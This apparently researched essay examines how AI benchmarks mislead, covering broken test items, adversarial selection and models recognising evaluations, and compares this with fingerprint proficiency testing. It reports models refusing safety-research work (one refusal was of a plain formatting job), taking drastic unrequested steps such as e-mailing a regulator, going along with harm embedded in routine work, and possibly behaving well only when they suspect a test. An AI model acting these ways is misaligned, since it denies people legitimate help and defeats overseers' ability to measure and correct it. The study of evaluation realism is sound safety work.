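A developer can also have a safety reason for raising a score. OpenAI used SWE-bench to judge whether its models could act autonomously in ways that might be dangerous, and impossible tasks would have hidden this ability. Removing them served that purpose and also doubled the model's score, so the choice of items alone doesn't reveal the motive. AI developers clearly have an interest in high scores, but it is an inference that this interest affects which items they choose. Sellers of fingerprint tests have a more direct incentive to use easy items, because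 their customers are the laboratories that want to pass.

### Keeping what current models fail

As AI systems improve, test makers turn to harder items. A test is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that their results barely distinguish them. By early 2025, leading models scored over 90% on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, and Phan and colleagues give this as their reason for building Humanity's Last Exam.

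Old items also lose value as developers train models on them or on close variants, according to *The Benchmark Ceiling*. The paper assumes that replacements cost more and more to write, because fewer people can write them.

Harder replacement tests can quickly become too easy as well. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that developers moved to this harder programming test as their models neared the maximum score on SWE-bench Verified. Within eight months, the best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3%.

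A direct way to make a test hard is to try candidate items on current models and keep only those the models fail, a method researchers call adversarial selection. Humanity's Last Exam is a fully documented example. Before a contributor could submit a question, the organisers' system tried it on several leading models and rejected it if they could answer it. Graduate-level reviewers then checked the remaining questions, followed by the organisers and other experts.

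Low scores on a test built from questions that models failed are partly a result of how the questions were chosen. Suppose two models each solve 60% of the candidate questions, with no relation between which ones they solve. If the test maker keeps only the questions that the first model failed, the first model scores 0% and the second 60%, assuming each would give the same answers again. In practice, the questions that different models solve overlap far more than this. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports that models had solved 165 problems at least once, and that 140 of these were solved in at least two of six groups of runs. A model used to select the questions is therefore at a smaller disadvantage than in the example, but the disadvantage is still a reason not to compare its score directly with that of a model that wasn't used.

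Adversarial selection also makes models look overconfident. Phan and colleagues found that models gave wrong answers with high confidence and had calibration errors (a measure of the mismatch between confidence and accuracy) above 70%. But if a model is right on 90% of the questions it answers with 90% confidence, a test maker who keeps only the ones it got wrong gets a set on which the model is 90% confident and always wrong. Some of the overconfidence on the exam may be real, but its size there doesn't show how overconfident models are on unfiltered questions.

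### Why failed items collect errors

Models fail an item because it is difficult or because the item is broken, for instance because the answer key is wrong. Keeping failed items therefore keeps the broken ones too. Write *e* for the share of candidate items that are broken and *m* for the share of sound items that models fail. If models fail every broken item, then

share of failed items that are broken = e / (e + m(1 − e))

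This is the precision formula again, with a failure as the alarm and a broken item as the positive case. The table applies it to 1,000 items, 50 of which are broken.

| Sound items that models fail | All failed items | Broken items among them | Share broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 905 | 50 | 6% |
| 50% | 525 | 50 | 10% |
| 10% | 145 | 50 | 34% |
| 2% | 69 | 50 | 72% |

If 5% of a test's items are broken and models fail all of those plus 10% of the sound ones, about a third of the failed items are broken. That share grows as models improve, because they solve more of the sound items but still fail the broken ones. The items that models still fail on a saturated test can therefore seem very hard when many of them are broken. A test maker who builds the next test from those items starts with a high error rate.

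The formula assumes that nobody catches the broken items and that no model passes one. Good reviewers reduce *e* by catching some of them. A model can pass a broken item if it has memorised the expected answer, or if the item is broken because its check accepts bad work.

### Two programming tests under audit

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) audits 138 of the 500 problems in a test that OpenAI helped to build. These problems were chosen because o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they found. The reviewers judged 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%) to have serious faults.

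In 49 of these, the checks required details that the description never mentioned. One task's checks required a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used another name failed. In 26 others, the checks covered features outside the description. For example, a task from a mathematics library described one problem, but its checks came from a change that had fixed three. The remaining seven had other faults.

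The 59.4% flaw rate from OpenAI's audit does not represent all of SWE-bench Verified, because OpenAI audited problems that a strong model had trouble with, where unfair checks should be most common. If the rate held for the whole test, 297 problems would be flawed. The best score at the time was 80.9%, or about 404 problems solved, so that system would have had to solve at least 200 of the flawed ones. That is unlikely if, as OpenAI says, the faults make a problem extremely difficult or impossible.

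The audit instead supports a minimum of 16.4%, or 82 flawed problems out of 500, and the true share is higher if any of the 362 unaudited problems are flawed. If all 82 were impossible, a system that didn't rely on remembered answers could score at most 83.6%. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in its written reasoning for one of them, it recalled the software's later release notes. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best score had risen from 74.9% over the previous six months. When scores are near a test's ceiling, little of a further gain may come from better programming, although these figures don't prove that memory produced the rise here.

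An earlier audit offers a rough test of whether errors are more common among failed items. Brand and Denain found 85 problems that none of five leading systems had solved. They examined 40 of these and judged 14 (35%) invalid, compared with an estimated error rate of 5% to 10% for the whole test. The formula predicts a difference in this direction. However, they extrapolated the overall figure from the unsolved problems instead of checking a random sample, so it isn't independent evidence. OpenAI later put the error rate at 16.4% or more, well above their range, perhaps because its larger teams found faults that two reviewers had missed or applied a stricter standard.

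OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro when it gave up SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter checked the 731 public tasks and flagged 286. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the whole set), and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. Unlike the 59.4%, this estimate describes the whole public set, because the filter checked every task. It would still be too low if the filter missed faults in the 445 tasks it did not flag.

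The best system passes 80.3% of the tasks although 30% are broken, so at least a tenth of the tasks must be both broken and passed. This is partly because some lenient checks accept incomplete work, a problem the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. Copying may also contribute to these passes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

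An audit that looks only at failures will rarely find lenient checks, because they turn failures into passes. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post published a day after OpenAI's recommendation, reports an audit of 100 randomly chosen problems. Lenient checks were the most common fault. In one task, new users were supposed to be able to register without an e-mail address, but both checks supplied one. The post also describes a plainly wrong answer key. The makers had copied checks from a version of the software that contained a bug, so the checks would reject a correct fix and accept the bug.

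Choosing items that models failed affects what an audit finds as well as which items go into a test. OpenAI's first audit could show that the score understated models' abilities on some problems, but it was poorly suited to showing where the score overstated them. Correcting a score requires checking passed items too.

### Errors in the hardest questions

FrontierMath shows that a test can contain many errors even if its makers don't choose items that AI systems failed. Expert mathematicians wrote the problems and other experts reviewed them. When Epoch AI had a random sample reviewed a second time, about one problem in 20 needed correction. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the original error rate at 7% and used 10% as a cautious figure. In May 2026, its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

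In the corrected version, released in June, Epoch changed 135 problems and removed 12, a total of 42% of the original 350. The share was 43% in the three easier tiers and 38% in Tier 4, the hardest, so errors did not become more common with difficulty in this test. The low early estimates suggest that reviewers often missed mistakes, which is understandable when a typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve.

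The early estimates affected how Epoch AI interpreted the results. In its October 2025 analysis, it expected that the models of the time would never solve more than 70% of the problems in the first three tiers, even with unlimited attempts. It assumed that 10% of the problems were unsolved because of errors and concluded that about 20% were probably too hard for the models. If a third of the problems had fatal errors, those errors alone could explain the entire unsolved 30%.

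As models improve, their answers help expose such faults. While testing GPT-5.2, Epoch found mistakes in two Tier 4 problems after marking correct answers wrong. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, the full correction raised every model's score but left their ranking much the same.

Humanity's Last Exam keeps questions that models fail, and its questions are hard to check. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* reports that the company found published evidence directly conflicting with 29% (±3.7 points) of the answers. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, puts the number of questions at 321 and adds that the evidence supported about half of the answers and left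 about a fifth open to interpretation.

The exam's makers ran their own check and found an error rate of 18%, or 25% under conditions closer to FutureHouse's. The right figure depends partly on how much disagreement among experts counts as an error. None of these percentages applies to the full exam, which also covers mathematics and the humanities, where wrong answers may be more or less common.

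FutureHouse blames the exam's incentive for contributors, who had to find questions that models got wrong. A question with a wrong answer key easily passes that filter. Later reviews should have caught such questions, but The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that experts spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully verify the answer.

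The formula shows that this explanation is plausible. If 5% of the candidate questions had wrong keys, and models failed 24% of the sound ones, 18% of the questions that passed the filter would have wrong keys. If models failed only 13% of the sound ones, the figure would be 29%. But FrontierMath had a higher error rate without such a filter, so difficulty and hurried review alone might have produced many of the errors. To separate the causes, researchers would need to audit the questions that the models answered correctly, which the filter removed.

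## What happens when test items do not look like real use

Artificial items can distort a score in two ways that reweighting can't correct. They may set a different task from real use, for instance by marking only the part of a job that a computer can check. This would affect the score of even a system that had no notion of a test. Artificial items may also reveal that they are a test, which distorts the score only if the model recognises this and acts differently because of it.

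### Code that passes the checks but not the review

In the open-source projects behind SWE-bench Verified, a fix has to pass automatic checks, and a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the code, has to read it and agree to merge it. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) applied the maintainers' standard to fixes that AI agents had written for the test, which makes it possible to compare the test's standard with a real one.

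According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four experienced maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written contributions. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the automated tests. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* puts the share at half to two-thirds, depending on the model.

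Maintainers sometimes reject good work, and METR's estimate of one half allows for this. Suppose, for example, that maintainers accept 70% of the fixes that deserve merging and none of the others. If they accept 35% of the agents' passing fixes, then about half of all the passing fixes deserved merging.

At that rate, an agent that scores 60% on the test would produce a mergeable fix for about 30% of the problems. The figure is rough because the checks also reject some correct fixes, as OpenAI's audits found, and maintainers might have merged a few of those. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would read the reviewer's comments and try again. METR therefore doesn't claim to have found a fundamental limit on what agents can do. The agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the share may differ for current ones.

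Some of the gap probably comes from checks that are too lenient. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added stricter checks to SWE-bench Verified and rescored the 30 leading agents. The table shows four of them, with the last column calculated from the two scores.

| Agent software and model | Original score | Score with stricter checks | Share of passes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| live-SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 77.4% | 65.4% | 16% |
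| Sonar Foundation Agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.0% | 64.2% | 14% |
| mini-SWE-agent, Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.4% | 58.0% | 22% |
| mini-SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 74.2% | 56.8% | 23% |

The same Gemini model appears twice, with different software connecting it to its tools. The gap between the two versions grew from 3.2 points under the original checks to 8.6 under the stricter ones, so lenient marking had hidden most of it. The Sonar agent rose from eighth place to second.

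The stricter checks removed between a seventh and a quarter of these agents' passes, while the maintainers rejected about half. The two studies covered different sets of agents, so their figures aren't directly comparable. But maintainers probably also rejected some working code for other reasons, such as being hard to maintain, which no automatic check of the program's output would detect.

Both studies made the grading stricter but did not change the problems. The agents still received a written report of a single fault, which is more clearly defined than many requests at work, so the studies measure only part of the effect of artificial test items.

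### OpenAI's recognition experiment

The second problem starts when a model can tell a test from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured this ability in GPT-5.2 at OpenAI. They collected the model's transcripts from real ChatGPT conversations, simulated conversations and traditional tests. They made the simulated conversations by taking real ones up to a user's message and having the model write a new reply. OpenAI uses such replays to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. The replays resemble blind tests of human examiners, in which the test case looks like ordinary work.

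The traditional tests included SWE-bench, the AIME mathematics competition and two private OpenAI tests. There were also two groups of alignment tests, which check whether a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. One group tested for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its instructions, and the other for reward hacking, in which it games the scoring instead of doing the task.

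The researchers used three measures. First, they gave each complete transcript to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether the transcript came from a test or from real use. Second, an automatic monitor searched the reasoning the model wrote before answering for explicit statements that it was in an alignment test. Third, another monitor looked for metagaming, which is reasoning about how the model's work will be overseen or scored.

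| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy labels the transcript a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.20–26.80% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| The reasoning shows metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

The ranges cover different groups of tests. All three rates in the simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations.

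The first row shows how easy the traditional tests are to spot, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.2 detected them while doing them. Only the copy that classified the transcripts had been told to look for tests. It relied mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style wording or a request for a file called `solution.py`. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled were from users trying out the model or looking for help with schoolwork.

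A model can also recognise a test without changing its answer. For example, a model that recognises a mathematics competition problem still has to solve it. Metagaming is more closely related to behaviour, because it at least shows the model considering the scoring as it works. Williams and colleagues also had an automatic judge assess whether such thoughts affected the model's decisions. The judge found an effect more often in alignment tests than in simulated conversations. But these findings are judgements about written reasoning, and the researchers didn't compare the model's actions with and without those thoughts.

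### How recognition can distort a score

A little algebra shows what else a tester needs to know. Write *Q* for the share of test items on which a model takes itself to be in a test, and *q* for the share of real cases on which it wrongly does so. Write *u* for its rate of misbehaviour when it suspects nothing, and *k* for the rate when it suspects a test. If the items are otherwise like the real cases, then

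rate in use − rate in test = (Q − q) × (u − k)

The gap is zero if the model suspects a test equally often in both settings, or if suspicion does not change its behavior. OpenAI's experiment addresses how often the model suspects a test in each setting. Only evidence about the model's behavior can show how much suspicion changes it.

In the worst case, a model behaves perfectly whenever it classifies a case as a test. Suppose it misbehaves in 1% of the cases it classifies as real. The lowest recognition rate that OpenAI found for traditional tests was 98.9%. At that rate, the test would show misbehaviour in 0.011% of cases, while the rate in use would be 0.946%, or 86 times as high. A test with simulated conversations would show at least 0.86%, which is close to the rate in use.

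That calculation assumes the model notices a test whenever a separate copy could. If it notices only when its reasoning mentions an alignment test, the highest rate in the table gives *Q* = 26.8%, and the test would show a rate of 0.73% when the rate in real use is about 1%. The same tests could be nearly useless or give a rate about a quarter too low, depending on which measure is closer to what the model notices.

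A test can also overstate the danger if a model misbehaves because it has inferred that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. In a test of ability, a model that detects the test might cheat and score too high, or deliberately underperform and score too low.

### Recognition rates also depend on the item mix

A recognition rate is itself a test score, so it depends on the cases chosen for the test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, built a benchmark to measure recognition and found that two choices by the tester affected the results.

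Their set has 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. The model under study reads each transcript and answers up to five questions about where it came from. The transcript's score is the share of answers that classify it as a test. Across 12 models, the AUROC for distinguishing tests from real use ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each company's closed models, the newest had the highest AUROC.

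The three OpenAI models tested on EvalDetectBench had AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.83. The rates in OpenAI's experiment imply an AUROC of about 0.97 or more for GPT-5.2, which was not one of the three. The choice of transcripts probably explains much of the difference. OpenAI compared its tests with ordinary ChatGPT conversations. In EvalDetectBench, almost half of the real transcripts are agentic, and most of those come from coding sessions, which can look much like programming tests.

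The answers also depend on how the questions are worded. GPT-5.4 almost never answered "test" when Li and colleagues asked about the motive behind transcripts from two benchmarks of practical work, but it did so at least 89% of the time when they asked about the origin of the same transcripts. Both answers are reasonable, since a benchmark task can serve a realistic purpose. A set of questions that works well for one model can work badly for another, and using a fixed set lowered the measured AUROC by up to 0.08. Li and colleagues therefore chose the questions separately for each model, using a fifth of the transcripts.

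The other choice is which model's transcripts to use as examples of real use. In an experiment where six models each judged transcripts from all six, every judge rated those by Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use. Which model wrote a transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores, when ideally it would account for none. A model can therefore seem better or worse at spotting tests because of which model wrote the real-use transcripts. Having the judge rewrite the last few replies didn't remove this bias. OpenAI's experiment largely avoids it, because GPT-5.2 wrote the real replies as well as the simulated ones.

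Li and colleagues treat the result of asking a model directly as an upper limit on its awareness of being tested, because a model that can't identify a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This holds only if the model answers honestly, and nobody has yet tested that assumption.

### Awareness that a model does not voice

Developers' safety reports usually give the share of transcripts in which a model's reasoning mentions being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) recounts that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of one frontier model because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

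A model that rarely mentions being tested does not necessarily fail to recognize tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5%. Yet the share of interactions in which the model mentioned a test without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Someone who saw only the figures for unprompted mentions would conclude that awareness was declining.

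A model's internal activity might reveal awareness of a test that its reasoning doesn't mention. Heidari and colleagues searched six models for a pattern of internal activity that separates test prompts from real-use prompts, and in every model they found one with an AUROC above 0.7. But the strength of this pattern on a given prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention a test, with all correlations below 0.19. At least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness, so there was little variation to predict, and a pattern with an AUROC near 0.7 misclassifies many prompts. The weak correlations may therefore reflect a poor measure of internal awareness as well as models not mentioning tests they recognize.

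Researchers lack a case where they know, for each prompt, whether the model noticed it was being tested. Donnelly and colleagues tried to create one. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe they are in a test. Further training removed most talk of tests from its reasoning. When a prompt identified it as one of that family, the model added the sign to 99.7% of its answers on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, but to only 5.0% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. It also added the sign to 14.8% of replies in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. The model evidently reacted far more to the look of an exam question than to dangerous content.

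The researchers then tested whether three families of methods for reading a model's internal activity could predict the sign before it appeared. None did so reliably. The model was trained to behave oddly, so this doesn't show how often ordinary models silently notice that they are being tested, but it does suggest that developers can't yet rely on such methods to find out.

### Whether suspicion changes conduct

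The most direct experiments change a model's belief about its situation without changing the task. Donnelly and colleagues summarise several of these. Schoen and colleagues (2025) inserted thoughts about being tested into models' reasoning or deleted them, and this changed how often the models took covert actions. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) altered models' internal activity to strengthen or weaken test awareness. This changed safety-related behaviour, but the size and even the direction of the change varied between models. Knecht and colleagues (2026) inserted or removed thoughts about being tested in open models and found at most small effects on their answers.

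These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies used different models and measured different behaviour. Thinking about oversight may strongly affect whether a model hides something but have little effect on how it answers a question. Models that mention tests more often tend to behave more safely, but this correlation is weaker evidence because training a model to be cautious might cause both.

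So at least some models can behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Nobody has a general figure for *u* − *k* that testers could use to correct a score. The direction of the difference also varies, so it is risky to assume that tests always make a model look better than it is.

### Copying the software around the model

A tester who can't correct for a model recognizing a test can try to make the test harder to recognize. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI research assistants would sabotage safety research. It built on Petri, an open tool in which one language model, the auditor, plays the user and invents the replies of the tools that the tested model calls. Without close guidance, the auditor tended to supply suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake replies.

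The researchers studied how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, communicates with the model behind it, and built a deployment scaffold that imitates Claude Code. A scaffold is the software around a model, including its standing instructions and tools. A model might suspect it is being tested because of the environment (an implausible tool or user) or because of the task itself. To separate these two causes and check whether the scaffold helped, the researchers summarised the tasks in AISI's own Claude Code sessions and ran the same tasks through the scaffold. They then showed models a real session and a simulated one and asked which was the test, so guessing would be right half the time.

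On these ordinary tasks, most models did worse than guessing, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. The scaffold had apparently removed most of the clues in the environment. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written all the real sessions, while each judge had written its own simulated ones. Given the bias that Li and colleagues later measured, differences in style between models may have affected the result.

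The sabotage scenarios were still easy to recognise as tests. The models often remarked that the situations were unusually sensitive and high-stakes. When they reasoned before acting, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 36.3% of cases and Opus 4.5 in 17.1%. Even after mentioning a possible test, the models often did the task as if it were real.

Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models they tested. That is some evidence of good conduct, but a model that sabotages only when it rates the chance of being watched as very low would have produced the same result. Their evidence that models refuse to help with safety research is better, because some refusals happened outside tests. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often refused in the scenarios, and Sonnet 4.5 also twice refused to help with the researchers' real work while they were preparing the study, once with a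 simple formatting job.

### Spending more computation on each scenario

Drafting each part of a scenario several times can also make it more convincing. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) changed how Petri's auditor chooses its next move. The auditor drafts four versions of the move. A copy of the tested model points out what might reveal each version as part of a test, the auditor revises it, and the copy picks the more convincing of the old and new versions. After two such rounds, the four remaining versions are compared in a knockout tournament, and the winner becomes the next message or tool reply.

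The researchers measured realism by giving the tested model a scenario and a real conversation and asking it which was more realistic. If the model couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the scenario 50% of the time.

| Tested model | Scenario chosen, standard Petri | Scenario chosen, with repeated drafting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
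| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

All four rates rose but remained far below parity. In a separate test on coding tasks, the researchers ran each model inside its maker's real agent software, such as Claude Code, and intercepted the messages between the two. This raised the rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 3% for Opus 4.8. Combining the two methods worked best on every model. When the researchers recreated ordinary coding sessions from the first message, neither method alone reached 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. AISI's near-parity with earlier Claude models may therefore not hold for newer ones.

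More lifelike scenarios also changed what the models did. Automatic judges scored three of the four models higher for concerning behaviour and GPT-5.5 lower. The scenarios had become longer and more gradual, with less blunt harmful requests, so the three increases do not necessarily mean that the models had been hiding misbehaviour from obvious tests. Sonnet 4.6 refused in the original scenarios, where the harm was announced openly, but in the new ones it went along with harm placed inside routine work, often after identifying the problem in its reasoning.

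GPT-5.5's score fell for a similar reason. Much of its concerning behaviour in the original scenarios involved drastic steps nobody had requested, such as e-mailing a regulator. It took these steps when it found evidence of wrongdoing, was bluntly ordered to drop the matter and had no human to turn to. The realistic scenarios never combined these three conditions. Reduced suspicion of being tested is unlikely to explain the drop, because the model had shown very little awareness of being tested even in the original scenarios.

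The experiment therefore shows that realism affects measured conduct, but as far as anyone can tell, mostly through the first problem, a change in the task. Artificial scenarios can also cause misconduct as well as conceal it. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026), whose audits of Google's Gemini agents found almost no sabotage once the environments were more realistic and contained fewer nudges to misbehave.

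Repeated drafting takes a lot of computation, which could be used for more attempts instead. When the researchers let the auditor take 235 turns over several versions of a conversation, instead of 30 turns in one, the worst version contained more concerning behaviour than the carefully drafted scenarios did, but it was much less realistic. More attempts are therefore better for stress tests meant to find failures, while careful drafting is better when the tester fears that a model is behaving well only for the test.

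### Simulating what the tools return

Conversations are fairly easy to replay because the text contains nearly all of the model's input. An agent's work is harder to replay because it depends on files, websites and services that have since changed. Testers can't safely connect an unreleased model to the live systems, because it might cause the harm the test is meant to prevent, such as leaking data or damaging something.

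Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' replies. They worked with about 120,000 past sessions in which OpenAI's staff had used the coding agent Codex. To check the simulation, they showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 the beginning of a session and two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked which ending was real. At first, the judge chose the simulated ending only 11.6% of the time.

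The researchers then gave the simulator more resources. It could consult the original session, so that a repeated command got the same reply and a temporary network failure could occur again. It could also run commands on a copy of the code as it stood at the time, look up what similar commands had returned in other sessions, and use network services with read-only access. With all of these, the judge chose the simulated ending 49.5% of the time, almost exactly parity.

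Parity means that this judge couldn't tell the two apart, but a more capable one might. The researchers tried to make the test demanding by alternating between improving the judge's instructions and improving the simulator's.

### Situations that are implausible in themselves

Better tools and more careful drafting can remove clues that an environment is a test, but some behaviour that worries safety researchers would occur only in extraordinary circumstances, such as when a model has a chance to copy itself to an outside server or is asked to help alter its successor's values. Few models have met such situations in ordinary work, so a model that can recognise its normal use has good reason to classify one as a likely test, even if the details are convincing.

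Making such a scenario more lifelike can also remove the thing it was meant to test. When Ahlqvist and colleagues pushed for realism, the scenarios followed their original instructions less closely. The score for following instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73 with GPT-5.5 as the critic, which took the purpose of the test into account much less often than Opus 4.8 did. Realism still improved among the scenarios that stayed on their subject, so the two goals conflict only partly.

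Souly and colleagues point out that this kind of suspicion doesn't necessarily make a test inaccurate. If the task itself arouses suspicion, it should do so in real use too. *Q* and *q* in the formula are equal for that kind of case, so the test gives the right rate even if suspicion strongly affects behavior. For example, a model that refuses to copy itself because it suspects a trap would also refuse when the opportunity was real.

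The argument holds only if the real situation would look as suspicious as the test. A real situation might come with months of consistent records and replies from many people, which a simulation of a few dozen messages can't match. A model might then classify the situation as real. Testers can check this for ordinary coding by comparing simulated sessions with real ones, but they have no real sessions to compare for a situation that has never happened.

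## How forensic laboratories test their examiners

Critics ask whether the tests given to fingerprint examiners are as hard as real work, and whether examiners perform differently when they know they are being tested. Critics ask the same questions about AI tests. The answers matter to courts because a mistaken fingerprint match can send an innocent person to prison.

A latent print is the mark a finger leaves on an object, often partial or smudged. An examiner compares it with known prints, taken under controlled conditions, and reports an identification (the same finger made both), an exclusion (different fingers did) or an inconclusive result. The known prints may come from a suspect or from a computer search of a large database. *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*, a 2016 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), describes this work. Examiners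 use their own judgement to choose which features to compare and to decide how much similarity is enough, so the only way to learn how often they are right is to test them on prints whose source is known.

### A twelve-question test

Accredited laboratories must take part in proficiency testing, and the leading US supplier of the tests is Collaborative Testing Services (CTS). Criminal Legal News' *Fingerprint Analysis*, which draws on reporting by The Intercept, describes a 12-question test from early 2018 that 360 people took. Laboratories pay more than $300 a person for such tests. Examiners know they are taking a test, and the material usually doesn't reproduce a full case.

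*Three Attorneys Participate in Fingerprint Proficiency Testing* (Max, Cavise and Gutierrez, 2019) describes how people use proficiency test results. Examiners cite their error-free tests when a judge is deciding whether to accept them as experts. For an examiner without professional certification, these results are often the only objective evidence of competence. Laboratories cite their pass rates as a sign that they have no quality problems, and some practitioners cite them as evidence that fingerprint errors are rare in general. All of these uses assume that the tests are hard enough for a pass to be evidence of competence.

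### Evidence that the tests are easy

Max, Cavise and Gutierrez are public defenders in Chicago with no training in comparing fingerprints. They took the 2018 test, and each missed one of the 12 questions. None matched a print to the wrong person. Of the 360 people who took the test along with them, 348 got a perfect score. Max told The Intercept that pass rates were in the mid to high nineties every year.

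Together, the lawyers answered 33 of 36 questions correctly, or 92%. Someone with a 92% chance on each question would get all 12 right about a third of the time, so a perfect score is weak evidence of expertise. It is also weak evidence of a low error rate, because an examiner who makes no mistakes on 12 questions could still have a true error rate as high as 22% on questions of the same kind, at 95% confidence. But three lawyers are a small sample, and they had a professional interest in showing the test was easy.

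Gardner, Kelley and Pan (2019), in *Latent Print Proficiency Testing*, surveyed 198 examiners who had just taken a CTS test, and used software to measure the quality of the test prints. The prints were high quality, and the examiners found the test relatively easy. Having a second examiner verify the result, as laboratories usually do, did little to reduce errors. In the test's favour, the examiners considered it representative of their casework, and it separated inexperienced examiners from experienced ones.

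A test can separate beginners from experienced staff and still show little about the differences among experienced staff. If 348 of 360 people get all 12 questions right, the average chance of success on each question is about 99.7%. In item response theory, the information a question gives about ability is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer. By that formula, it would take about 90 such questions to learn as much about a typical examiner's ability as from one question the examiner has an even chance of getting right. The test is therefore better at identifying people who shouldn't be doing the job than at measuring how well the others do it.

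A later survey helps explain why examiners considered the test representative. In *How do latent print examiners perceive proficiency testing*, Kelley, Gardner and colleagues (2020) asked 322 examiners about individual items in a CTS test. The items that examiners thought were most like real casework were also the hardest and had the lowest-quality prints. Examiners may have called the earlier test representative because it resembled the clearer prints in their work, even if it had too few poor-quality ones. If so, a larger share of poor-quality prints would make the test both harder and more realistic.

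### Commercial pressure and the purposes of a test

In August 2015, Christopher Czyryca, the president of CTS, spoke to the National Commission on Forensic Science, which advised the US Department of Justice. According to PCAST, he said that "Easy tests are favored by the community." The commission's *Facilitating Research on Laboratory Performance* (2016) records that he had been under commercial pressure to make the tests easier.

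Pressure for easy tests is mostly inferred in the case of AI, but here the seller described it himself. Examiners may not share their laboratories' interest in easy tests. Criminal Legal News reports that CTS often hears from technicians that the tests are too easy and unlike their work.

A test that is easy to pass may still serve its purpose. In a May 2016 draft of *Optimizing Human Performance in Crime Laboratories through Testing and Feedback*, the National Commission distinguished five purposes of testing, which call for different samples.

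| Purpose | Suitable samples | What an error may show |
|---|---|---|
| Validation: learning when a method stops working | Very difficult ones, hard enough to cause errors | Where the method's limits lie |
| Training experienced examiners | Difficult ones, with the answers given afterwards | What the examiner needs to learn |
| Estimating error rates | Ones that copy routine casework | How often errors occur in such cases |
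| Checking minimum competence | Ones that a competent examiner should find fairly easy | That the examiner may not be ready for casework |
| Quality control | Ones that staff handle exactly like ordinary work | A fault in training, equipment or procedure |

The commission compared current proficiency tests to a driving test, which keeps incompetent drivers off the road but can't show how well someone would drive on an icy mountain road. The draft compared validation to testing chains by pulling them until they break. If hardly any break, the test was too gentle to reveal their strength. A high error rate in validation is therefore nothing to be ashamed of, and the commission urged laboratories to overcome their "aversion to error".

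The adopted version of the paper, which passed unanimously in September 2016, warns against estimating error rates from unusually difficult samples. It suggests separate estimates for kinds of comparison that differ in difficulty, which would give a tester the figures needed for reweighting. Easy tests can't supply the error rate either. In 2010, CTS had warned against using its summary reports to determine a forensic discipline's error rate, because that would require a differently designed study. People who cite high pass rates in court as evidence of a low error rate are ignoring this advice.

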